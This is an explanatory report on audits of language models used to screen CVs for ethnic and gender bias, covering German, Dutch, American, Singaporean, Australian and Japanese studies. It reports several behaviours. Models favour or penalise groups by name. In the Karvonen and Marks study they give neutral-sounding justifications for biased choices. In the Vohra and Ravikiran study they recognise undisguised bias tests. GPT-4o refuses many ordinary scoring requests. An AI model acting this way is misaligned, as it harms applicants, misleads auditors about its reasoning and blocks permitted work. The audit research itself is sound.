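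Crabtree and colleagues recommend using several names per group. This also makes sense when testing models, which can score names from the same group differently. Researchers who want to isolate race can also choose names that respondents associate with similar incomes and education. For European labour markets, Martiniello and Verhaeghe recommend combining the name with other signals of origin, such as the languages listed on the CV, as the GEMM experiment did.

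Auditors also need to check whether the names on a European list signal gender clearly. Belgian respondents recognised the gender of only 62.5% of Turkish names, and just 13% recognised "Sevgi Gül" as a woman. If a model has the same difficulty, an audit that compares Turkish women with Turkish men may find no difference because the model cannot tell them apart.

### Photographs and the headscarf

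German CVs customarily include a photograph, which can carry a much stronger signal than the name. *Discrimination against Female Migrants Wearing Headscarves* (Weichselbaumer, 2016) used these photographs to test the effect of a headscarf. Weichselbaumer sent 1,474 applications for office jobs in seven German cities, one to each employer. The applicant was either "Sandra Bauer" or "Meryem Öztürk", and every photograph showed the same woman, who wore a headscarf in half of the Öztürk applications. Both applicants had the same qualifications and had done all their schooling and training in Germany.

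| Occupation | Sandra Bauer | Meryem Öztürk, no headscarf | Meryem Öztürk, headscarf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 12.8% | 9.6% | 3.7% |
| Accountant | 29.0% | 19.0% | 5.8% |
| Chief accountant | 27.3% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| All | 18.8% | 13.5% | 4.2% |

Overall, the applicant with the headscarf had to send about 4.5 times as many applications as Sandra Bauer to get the same number of callbacks. Their callback rates differed by 14.6 percentage points. The Turkish name alone accounts for 5.3 points, and the headscarf for the other 9.3. A name-swap audit would detect only the 5.3 points, because the Öztürk applications with and without the headscarf carry the same name.

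The gap in callback rates for the Turkish name is close to the one Thijssen and colleagues found in Germany. But employers in Weichselbaumer's study replied positively to far fewer applicants, so the callback ratio is only 0.72. This would fail the four-fifths test, which Thijssen and colleagues' result passed.

Some employers may have objected to the headscarf in the application photograph rather than to the woman wearing it. Weichselbaumer replies that the headscarf disadvantages the applicant either way. She chose a modern style that left the throat uncovered, to suggest that the applicant was not particularly strict about religion. A more traditional style might have led to an even larger penalty. A written signal of religion had a much weaker effect in the German part of GEMM, where Di Stasio and colleagues found no clear penalty for volunteering at a Muslim organisation.

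Weichselbaumer also tested whether more information about an applicant would reduce discrimination. About a third of the applications included a reference letter that praised the applicant's work and character. The letter narrowed the gap, but only because it made employers less interested in Sandra Bauer. Weichselbaumer suggests that employers already expected a German applicant to be excellent, and the letter described someone merely good. An audit that reports only gaps would show an improvement, although Meryem Öztürk's chances did not clearly rise.

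The effect of a photograph also differs between countries. In *Discrimination unveiled*, Fernández-Reino, Di Stasio and Veit ran a harmonised experiment on Muslim women in Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, signalling religion with a headscarf or with volunteering at a Muslim community centre. TRT World's *Denied jobs, hijab 'discrimination unveiled' in the Netherlands, Germany* (2022) reports that they found strong discrimination against veiled women in Germany and the Netherlands, mostly in jobs with face-to-face customer contact, and less in Spain. Weichselbaumer found no such effect of customer contact, but she could have missed it because she put contact with customers and with colleagues in one category, which covered 65% of her job advertisements.

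Physical appearance can matter even without a religious symbol. For *In your face*, Polavieja, Lancee and colleagues (2023) sent 12,783 applications to employers in the same three countries. They varied the applicant's ancestry, signalled mainly by the name, separately from the appearance in the photograph. Appearance had its own effect in Germany and the Netherlands. In Spain, the researchers found discrimination only for particular combinations of appearance and ancestry.

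If the screening software extracts only the text of a CV, the model cannot respond to the photograph, although a recruiter who later opens the shortlisted CVs still can. If the software sends the whole page to a model that processes images, the photograph becomes part of the input, and an audit that uses plain-text CVs would not test its effect, even if it tried many names.

### Does removing the name solve the problem?

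Employers can delete names from CVs before a model receives them. A name-swap audit of such a system will almost certainly find no difference, because the two versions of each CV are identical once the names are gone. The system could still treat groups differently, because other parts of a real CV can reveal the applicant's origin and gender.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied these other signals in Singapore. They wrote 100 CVs without names for real local job advertisements. They made 40 versions of each, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a Malay applicant might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, while a male applicant might build computers and a female one bake pastries. None of the advertisements required a particular language.

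Language models could infer both ethnicity and gender from these details. The models tested had F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy for which 1 is perfect, of 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. They inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages. Without the languages, Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score fell from 0.972 to 0.130. The models inferred gender from the other details, of which activities contributed the most.

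The details also affected hiring decisions. The researchers asked 18 models to compare each version with the original CV, which had no such details. On average, the best-treated of the eight groups won these comparisons 6.5 percentage points more often than the worst-treated. Some difference among eight groups would arise by chance, but the order was largely consistent across models, with Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally near the top and Malay and Indian applicants near the bottom. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the difference, and the average rose slightly to 7.2 points.

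One objection is that some of the details are relevant to the job, since an employer might reasonably value a robotics club. Tan and colleagues therefore also tested four models on CVs that differed only in the stated language, and the Chinese version won most often in all four. They deliberately used obvious stereotypes, so the results show how models can respond to strong signals, not how often the models discriminate against real applicants. They warn against assuming that the signals or the differences between groups carry over to other countries.

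The method is easy to adapt. A Dutch version could list Turkish or Arabic among an applicant's languages. A name-swap audit that lists only Dutch and English for every applicant would miss the model's response to that line. Deleting the line from real CVs is not an obvious solution, because some employers need staff who speak Turkish or Arabic.

A CV written by a language model can reveal gender even after the name and other explicit signals are removed. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested this in German in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, divided equally between German and Turkish men and women, and had several models write a CV for every combination. They then deleted the names and personal details and replaced gendered forms such as *Beraterin* (a female consultant) with neutral ones.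 Finally, they trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the original name's gender and origin from the remaining words, and tested it on profiles it had not seen.

The classifier identified gender correctly for 82.5% of the CVs written by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% of those by the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The most useful clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use forms of *Fachmann*, and Gemini used *Profi*. Employers who use neutral job titles to hide gender could therefore still reveal it by which neutral word they choose.

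Origin was much harder to recover. Accuracy was 50.0% for GPT-4o-mini and the same Qwen model, 52.1% for Gemini, and highest, at 56.6%, for a larger Qwen model. This is consistent with the Singapore study, because the profiles contained no information about ethnicity and any signal had to come from the name given to the model. Real applicants of Turkish origin may list Turkish as a language or mention a Turkish association. GPT-4o-mini also sometimes listed Turkish as the applicant's mother tongue, which would reveal the origin to any recruiter but happened too rarely to raise the classifier's average accuracy far above chance.

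Leininger and colleagues measured what the CVs reveal but did not test whether a screening model would use it to reject anyone. Their results still show a gap in the usual audit design. Applicants increasingly use language models to write their CVs, and recruiters use them to summarise candidates, so the name can affect the wording before screening begins. A name-swap audit misses this effect because it puts different names on the same finished CV. To detect it, auditors would need to change the name before the model writes the CV and then screen the resulting texts.

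## What audits in American English have found

Most available audits of screening models use American names and English CVs, and their results conflict. Depending on the study, models favour White applicants, Black applicants or neither. One model favoured women in one test and men in another.

### Embedding models that favoured White names

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B. They took 554 publicly available CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executive to secondary school teacher, and put a name at the top of each CV. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans, so only the first name signalled race and gender. For each job description, they selected the 10% of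 CVs most similar to it and checked whether one group was overrepresented.

The audit covered three models and nine occupations, giving 27 tests. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of them and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men did better than Black men in every test, but the results were more even among women, with White names ahead in 48.1% of tests and Black names in 25.9%. These percentages measure how often a group did better, not by how much, so the 85.1% is not comparable with the 3.2-point gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers.

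The result also depended on which names the researchers chose. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the names of Black men, to reflect the larger White population. When Wilson and Caliskan replaced them with White names that were no more common than the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

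The main test is defensible because real White applicants do tend to have more common names, and it makes little difference to a rejected applicant whether the model penalised her race or the rarity of her name. But the distinction matters for whether audit results transfer between languages. A Turkish first name may be rare in English text but fairly common in German text. If rarity causes the penalty, the penalty could change with the language the model was trained on, even if Turkish ethnicity itself has no effect on the model's output.

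### 361,000 CVs with scores out of 100

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions, then added a name that signalled race and gender. The table compares each group with White men who had similar CVs. Its last column is for an employer who accepts everyone scoring at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

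| Group | Score difference (out of 100) | Difference in chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

An audit of race alone would have largely missed this pattern. The bonus for Black women offset most of the penalty for Black men, so Black applicants as a whole scored 0.074 points below White applicants, which was only marginally significant. The differences are also small by the four-fifths standard. Even the widest, between Black men and Black women, gives a ratio of roughly 0.91.

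The researchers later added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. They report in their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men below White men.

The applicant's address made some difference too. GPT-3.5 favoured women more strongly when they applied from California or New York than from Florida, Georgia or Texas, and its penalty for Black men seemed larger in those last three states. An and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because five states are too few to show that politics is the reason. But if results can change between American states, they might also change between the United States and Europe. The researchers warn that models trained on American data could reproduce American biases abroad or respond unpredictably to local social hierarchies.

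### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

The audit by Gao and colleagues is the best source for comparing models, because all fourteen received the same prompt and the same 24,024 pairs of applicants for 6,006 entry-level postings. The researchers modelled it on a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters at 108 large American companies. For the gender test, Gao and colleagues compared men and women with names associated with the same race.

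In the table, a positive gap favours White applicants or men, and a negative one favours Black applicants or women. Gaps in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Model | Yes rate (race test) | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
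| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
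| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The White advantage for GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. The nine later models with a significant racial gap favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those gaps, for Gemini and Grok, are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models at once. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women.

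Most of these gaps would easily pass the four-fifths test. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap, but its ratio is still about 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap would fail. The model answered yes for 25% of applicants in the gender test, so a gap of 5.80 points means it answered yes for about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79. It had no significant racial gap, so an auditor who tested only race would have cleared it.

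Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. In their account, early models reproduced the biases in that text, and later training overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this sequence, with gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points. The other models in the table fit it less well. GLM-5.1, the newest, still favours Black names by 1.60 points, and two Llama models released a few months apart differ by almost three points. The table also includes only one model from the older generation. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to its bias. The explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because the researchers did not observe how any developer trained its models.

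### One model, two directions

GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' experiment but favoured men in Gao and colleagues', a difference that model generation cannot explain. Both experiments used entry-level American jobs, but An and colleagues asked the model for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. The CVs, the names and possibly the exact model version also differed.

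The pass rate may be part of the reason. GPT-3.5 answered yes to 91% of applicants, so the yes-or-no test could only show a difference among the few it might reject, while a score can differ for anyone. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes a similar disagreement between two other CV audits, both of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

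Comparing applicants side by side can produce a larger gender gap than judging them separately. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model significantly favoured women. When the same models rated each CV alone from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible and no model showed a significant difference.

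Rozado argues that comparing CVs reveals biases that rating them separately conceals. That may be right, but when a model has to choose between two nearly equal CVs, even a tiny preference can decide many of the choices. The preference would have much less effect if an employer used the model only to reject clearly unqualified applicants.

The result of an audit therefore depends heavily on whether the model may declare a tie. Chen and Xiao (2026) studied this in *Beyond the Name*, using Australian rather than American CVs. They wrote 620 versions of 20 CVs, changing only a final section on community work, activities and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When they forbade ties, the comparison with Anglo applicants produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models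 declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

The models identified the suggested background about 76% of the time, even though every CV listed English as the only language, so they had not simply failed to notice the signals. This also qualifies the Singapore finding that languages reveal almost everything. When the models scored applicants individually, the scores of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

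Even how the groups rank can depend on the task. In the Singapore experiment, Tan and colleagues found that Indian applicants did worst when models compared CVs directly, while Malay women did worst when models scored and shortlisted CVs.

Some models only summarise CVs for whoever scores or chooses applicants. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, generated nearly a million such summaries under names from eight groups defined by race and gender. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The sentence on how well the applicant suited the job changed slightly more, mostly in rare, extreme cases. When another model made hiring judgements from the summaries, the changes went in both directions and no group consistently did worse. This system could pass an audit of group averages even though a different name would have changed the outcome for some applicants.

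### When the wording of the prompt matters

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias with a simple prompt of the kind many audits use, which included an instruction not to discriminate. Then they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12%. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

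The models made biased decisions even though the prompt still included an instruction not to discriminate. Asking them to reason before answering did not expose the bias, because they gave neutral-sounding justifications for their decisions.

This finding is compatible with the null result that Vohra and Ravikiran reported for rewording. Vohra and Ravikiran only rephrased the instructions, while Karvonen and Marks added information and made the employer more selective. The two studies' results may also differ partly because they used different models. Rewording a prompt probably has little effect on an audit's result, but a vendor should repeat the audit if it adds a client's company profile or makes the prompt more selective because a vacancy attracts many applicants.

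When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under two phrasings, the new phrasing had an effect of 0.01 points on Black applicants' ratings on a five-point scale. Their first comparison had seemed to show a drop of 0.32 points, but the Black names in that part of the experiment were on weaker applications. The same mistake would be easy to make with translated CVs if the Dutch set happened to pair minority names with slightly worse candidates.

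### The order of the candidates

In Rozado's experiment, the models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. That is 13.5 percentage points above an even split, about twice the advantage of having a woman's name. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first candidate and one favoured the second.

Vohra and Ravikiran directly compared order and demographic effects in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They first gave the models four identical applications under names associated with different races. The models ranked them equal every time and, when asked what the request was for, usually described it as a test of bias. But the models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of anything specific to race.

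The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality and rotating the names and positions among them. The models then recognised the test only 2% of the time. Being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. Both effects are small, and the margin of error is too wide to say that order matters more than race or gender in these models.

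Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, found that the position models favour depends on the quality of the CVs. Models tended to choose the first of two strong CVs and the second of two weak ones. Roy and colleagues found a preference for later candidates so strong that two of their four models picked the better CV less than half the time when it came first.

Yin and colleagues tested whether models choose a candidate by position only when they have no preference. They presented each pair of candidates in both orders, at a setting where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. If the choice flipped with the order, they repeated the question many times at a setting that makes answers more varied. Sometimes one candidate then won more often across both orders, so the model did have a preference and the order had overridden it. In those cases, the model had initially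 chosen the less preferred candidate in one of the two orders.

Auditors can keep the order of candidates from distorting a comparison between groups by placing each group in every position equally often. But this does not protect applicants from order effects in actual hiring. If an employer's software lists candidates alphabetically, an advantage for the first position favours surnames early in the alphabet, which are more common in some minorities than in others. A name-swap audit that presents one CV at a time would not detect this effect.

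### What a European employer can infer

Of these results, the gender findings are the most likely to hold elsewhere. Recent chat models that show a gender gap in English mostly favour women, whether they score candidates, compare them or answer yes-or-no questions about them. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found significant bias against men in at least one industry for seven of ten models. A similar gap is a reasonable prediction to test on Dutch or German CVs, but not a safe assumption, because the embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested more often favoured men, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear difference.

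The audits don't support a comparable prediction for race. Even in English, the direction of bias differs between models and between tasks, and none of these studies indicates how Turkish or Moroccan applicants would fare. A pass under the four-fifths rule is more likely to carry over, but mainly because many models accept a large share of applicants.

The disagreements also make it harder to tell whether language caused a difference between two results. If a model favours women by two points on English CVs and men by one point on German ones, German may be the cause, but GPT-3.5's preference reversed by about as much between two English experiments. The auditor should first vary the task, the job details and the order of candidates in English to see how much the result changes. A German result is good evidence that language had an effect only if it falls outside that range.

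## Audits run in Dutch, German and Japanese

An employer in Ghent or Hamburg could audit a model on local CVs, in the local language and with local names, instead of relying on American results. Researchers have done this in Dutch and Japanese, and partly in German. In a Dutch audit, an early ChatGPT model gave slightly lower scores to every group without Dutch names, including White Americans. In a Japanese audit, newer models tended to favour women, as most recent chat models do in English.

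### ChatGPT and Flemish vacancies

In *Computer says ‘no’*, Lippens (2024) tested GPT-3.5, then free to use through ChatGPT, in June 2023. He took 1,920 vacancies from the Flemish public employment service's website, covering 23 occupations from truck driver to IT project leader. He paired each vacancy with 18 CVs, one for every combination of nine origins and two genders, making 34,560 pairs. "Dutch" applicants had names typical of Dutch speakers, including Flemish ones. The other names were Arab, Asian, Black American, Central African, Eastern European, Hispanic, Turkish and White American.

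All applicants were Belgian nationals with a relevant bachelor's degree and suitable experience. The 18 CVs for each vacancy differed only in the applicant's name. The vacancy, CV and instructions were in Dutch. ChatGPT received one CV at a time and rated from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite the applicant to an interview. It refused when Lippens asked it outright to judge two applicants by their ethnic background, but it did score CVs submitted separately.

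Applicants with Dutch names scored 67.62 on average and the rest 65.92. All eight other groups scored significantly lower than the Dutch one, by 0.96 points (White American) to 2.42 points (Eastern European). Making the model's answers more random did not change these gaps.

GPT-3.5 gave a score of exactly 70 in 42% of cases and exactly 50 in another 25%, so the difference in averages largely reflects how often it gave a 70, rather than a loss of a point or two for each applicant. An employer who invited everyone scoring at least 60 would invite 74.9% of Dutch applicants and 69.2% of the others, a gap of 5.7 percentage points and a ratio of 0.92. With a cut-off of 75, the rates would be 18.8% and 16.0%, a smaller gap of 2.8 points but a worse ratio of 0.85. With a cut-off of 50, the employer would invite about 97% of all applicants, and the audit would find almost no difference between the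 groups.

### The penalty for White American names

White Americans are not a disadvantaged minority in most accounts of the labour market, so their lower scores need another explanation. Lippens attributes them at least partly to the language of the prompt. In a Dutch text, the model may give higher scores to names common in Dutch.

Black American names scored 0.88 points below White American ones. Both sets of names are foreign in a Dutch text, so the prompt language should affect them about equally, and Lippens interprets the difference as mainly ethnic bias. GPT-3.5 also favoured White over Black American names in Gao and colleagues' English audit, although that audit used different jobs, names and questions.

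If every foreign name lost 0.96 points for being foreign, this would account for about two-thirds of the Arab penalty and two-fifths of the Eastern European one. But there is no reason to assume that the effect is equal for all groups or comes from language alone. The vacancies and the applicants' addresses were Flemish too, so the model might have favoured local names even if Lippens had translated everything into English. American names are also presumably rarer in Dutch text, and Wilson and Caliskan found that name frequency could reverse an audit's result.

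The model may also have associated foreign names with poorer Dutch. The combined penalty for the other groups was about 1.9 points in vacancies that required very good Dutch and 1.3 in those that required good Dutch, although the CVs listed the same language skills. Lippens compares this to statistical discrimination by employers. He also found clear penalties in full-time jobs and day work, which he takes as a sign that the model favours Dutch applicants for jobs with better conditions. The evidence for this is weaker because only 60 of the 1,920 vacancies were part-time and about 5% involved anything other than day work.

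### The order of groups among employers and in the model

The table compares GPT-3.5 with human employers. Each ratio is a group's invitation rate divided by the majority's. The GPT-3.5 ratios assume a cut-off of 75, near which Lippens found the largest relative differences. The employer ratios come from his summaries of field experiments. They cover Black applicants in general, and the worldwide ratio for Turks includes other Western Asians.

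| Group | GPT-3.5, points below Dutch names | GPT-3.5, ratio | Employers worldwide, ratio | Employers in Belgium, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White American | 0.96 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Arab | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Central African | 1.55 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 1.63 | 0.83 | 0.92 | – |
| Turkish | 1.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Black American | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 0.81 | 0.67 | – |
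| Eastern European | 2.42 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Arab applicants fare worst with employers worldwide, but GPT-3.5 penalized them less than any other group except White Americans. An auditor who chose which groups to test from the worldwide ranking might therefore have left out Eastern Europeans, whom GPT-3.5 scored lowest.

Eastern Europeans also do worst in the Belgian experiments, followed by Arab, Turkish and Black applicants. At a cut-off of 75, GPT-3.5 ranked Eastern European, Arab and Turkish applicants in the same order, with Central Africans level with Turks. This is weak evidence that the model had learned Belgian employers' preferences, because its ratios for these four groups differ by only 0.03 and, in average scores, Arab applicants had the smallest penalty of the four.

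Every group passes the four-fifths test at this cut-off, though Asians only just pass. Belgian employers would fail it for Eastern European and Arab applicants. Lippens concludes that the model generally discriminated less than human recruiters, but he warns that the experiments used different names and comparison groups. The selection rates are at least comparable, since with a cut-off of 75 the model would invite 16% to 19% of applicants, close to the roughly 20% who get a positive response in field experiments.

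A model that is less biased than recruiters can still make the whole process more discriminatory if recruiters choose from its shortlist. For Eastern Europeans, multiplying the model's ratio of 0.83 by the Belgian employers' 0.73 gives 0.61. This assumes that recruiters would treat shortlisted applicants as they treat everyone else, which may not be true.

### Differences between names in the same group

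Scores varied more between names within a group than between groups. Among Central African men, "Tanguy Mangala" averaged 69.69 and "Gaetan Bihsinga" 62.64. Among Turkish women, "Meryem Yüksel" averaged 68.78 and "Esma Aydin" 63.65. An auditor who had picked only Mangala and Yüksel would have found that both groups scored higher than the average Dutch applicant, while one who had picked only Bihsinga and Aydin would have reported penalties of four or five points.

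Some of this variation is probably chance. Lippens used 812 combinations of first name and surname, so each received about 43 scores on average. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points. Even if the model treated all names in a group identically, a name's average score would often differ from the group's by two points and occasionally by four. A seven-point difference between two names chosen from dozens is therefore not very surprising, and Lippens cautions that some names may have too few scores to compare.

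Short lists of names are unreliable whether the differences between names are real or due to chance. An auditor needs many names to represent a group if the differences are real, and many scores for each name if they are due to chance. The overall penalty for non-Dutch names is fairly reliable because it is based on hundreds of names, but the order of Hispanic, Turkish and Black American applicants is not, because neighbouring groups differ by only about 0.1 points.

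Gender had no significant effect on average, but its effect varied by origin and job. Lippens's estimates imply that Turkish women scored 2.64 points below Dutch women, while Turkish men scored 0.86 points below Dutch men. The men's penalty is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. An audit that used only men's names could therefore have missed most of the bias against Turkish applicants.

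Among applicants for site manager jobs, men averaged 66.8 and women 64.6. Among applicants for jobs selling clothing accessories, women averaged 72.5 and men 70.1. Field experiments on employers have found a similar pattern. An audit of GPT-3.5 that covered only construction or only retail would have misrepresented its overall gender bias.

### The Dutch government's benchmark

Lippens tested one model that is now obsolete. A benchmark that others can rerun on new models is more useful to an employer choosing software today. *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) presents one for hiring decisions, which was developed with the Dutch interior ministry and covers gender and country of origin. Burema, Schuth and colleagues found some bias in all four models they tested: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Dutch model GEITje and the European model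 EuroLLM.

In the benchmark, the model reads a short Dutch prompt rather than a CV and decides whether to hire the person described. Burema (2025) wrote prompts of this kind by hand in *Evaluating Dutch Social Bias in Large Language Models*. An example in the City of Amsterdam's *Dutch LLM Overview* describes an experienced applicant for a data scientist job in an innovation department. The explicit version describes the applicant as, for instance, Moroccan, Surinamese or Dutch, while the implicit version gives only a first name, such as Yassine, Avinash or Daan. For gender, the explicit groups are men, women and non-binary people.

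Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, ran the benchmark on 31 models for the City of Amsterdam. For each model, they report the largest difference in hiring rates between any two groups. The table shows this difference, in percentage points, for ten of the models. The "explicit" columns show results for what the researchers call gender prompts, which appear to be the ones that state the applicant's group.

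| Model | Gender, explicit | Gender, first name | Origin, explicit | Origin, first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 16 | 1 | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 70B | 2 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
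| GEITje 7B Ultra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most models with a sizeable gap, stating the applicant's group has a much larger effect than giving a first name. Eight of the 31 models have a gap of about ten points or more when the prompt states the applicant's origin, but only three have one that large for first names. Gemma 3 27B would get a perfect result on a test that used only first names, yet its hiring rates differ by up to 23 points when the prompt states the applicant's gender. A result for one kind of signal therefore does not reliably predict the result for the other, even within one language and one benchmark.

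A small gap between first names may mean that the model ignores origin or that it failed to infer origin, since a first name without a surname is a weaker signal. Prompts that state nationality avoid this problem but are less realistic, since applicants rarely introduce themselves that way. These prompts are closer to a CV that lists a nationality or place of birth.

The table also omits the direction of each gap, so GPT-5's 15 points could come from a penalty for one minority or a preference for another. A Dutch employer could use the table to rule out a model, but not to learn which applicants the model would disadvantage. The origin test probably compares more groups than the gender test, which makes a large maximum gap more likely by chance alone.

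A gap of zero can also be misleading, because a model that gave the same answer to every prompt would have no gap, however bad it was at choosing staff. Samson and colleagues found that the two models built for Dutch had little measured bias but were low in quality. They also reported gaps of zero for GEITje, while Burema and colleagues found bias in the same model. Small gaps in the later test may have been rounded to zero, or the two teams may have used different settings.

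The city's published score for each characteristic averages the explicit and first-name results. GPT-5's origin score of 9 points, for example, averages an explicit gap of 15 and a first-name gap of 3. Samson and colleagues simplified the overview because the officials they interviewed found technical leaderboards hard to interpret. But anyone screening CVs that don't state nationality needs the separate figures.

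Prompt wording affected all four models that Burema and colleagues tested in Dutch. Vohra and Ravikiran detected no effect of rewording in English, but they used newer models and longer applications. Rewording a prompt of one or two sentences changes much of the information the model has. The Dutch result therefore does not show that models are more sensitive to wording in Dutch than in English.

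### Women's names on Japanese CVs

Japan is a useful test of whether the preference for women found in English-language tests depends on Western settings. Women hold only about 11% of management positions there, so a model that reproduced local patterns might favour men for senior jobs. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60 CVs, half from finance and half from healthcare. They submitted each CV to a fictional Japanese company for both a management or professional job (finance manager or doctor) and a lower-status one (secretary or nurse).

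The researchers put each CV under 12 men's and 12 women's names, all with the common surname Sato. They chose first names whose final sound and final written character strongly indicate gender, such as Haruto for men and Honoka for women. Five models scored every version in Japanese on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers ran the test three times, making 43,200 requests in total: once normally, once with an instruction to ignore the name and gender, and once with the names removed.

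With the names visible, women scored 0.16 points higher on average. The effect was positive in all five models but not statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. It was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Women also scored 0.14 points higher on how well they would fit into a Japanese workplace. The researchers take this as a sign that the models applied a general preference rather than knowledge of Japanese corporate culture.

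The preference appeared in all four jobs and was about as strong for doctors and finance managers as for nurses. In Dutch, the direction of GPT-3.5's preference had depended on the occupation. The difference could be due to the models or the setting, because Lippens, who tested GPT-3.5, used none of the five models that Hoffstedde and colleagues tested.

An explicit instruction to disregard the applicant's name and gender did not significantly reduce the effect. Removing the name eliminated it, because the male and female requests were then identical. These identical requests still got different scores 17% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. The standard deviation of these differences was 0.57 points, more than three times the average advantage for women of 0.16 points, so an auditor with a handful of CVs could not reliably detect an effect that small.

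GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name. The researchers left it out of that part of the analysis because the CVs it scored may differ from those it refused. The City of Amsterdam likewise discards a model's bias scores if a content filter blocks some prompts or the answers come in the wrong format. An employer whose software removes names therefore needs to check that the model still assesses every applicant.

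The Japanese CVs came from JobFair, a collection of real American CVs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 converted them into Japanese in the standard Japanese form, but the schools, employers and careers were essentially American. Claude was also one of the five models that scored the converted CVs, and it might favour its own style. Neither problem should affect the comparison between men and women much, because both had the same CVs.

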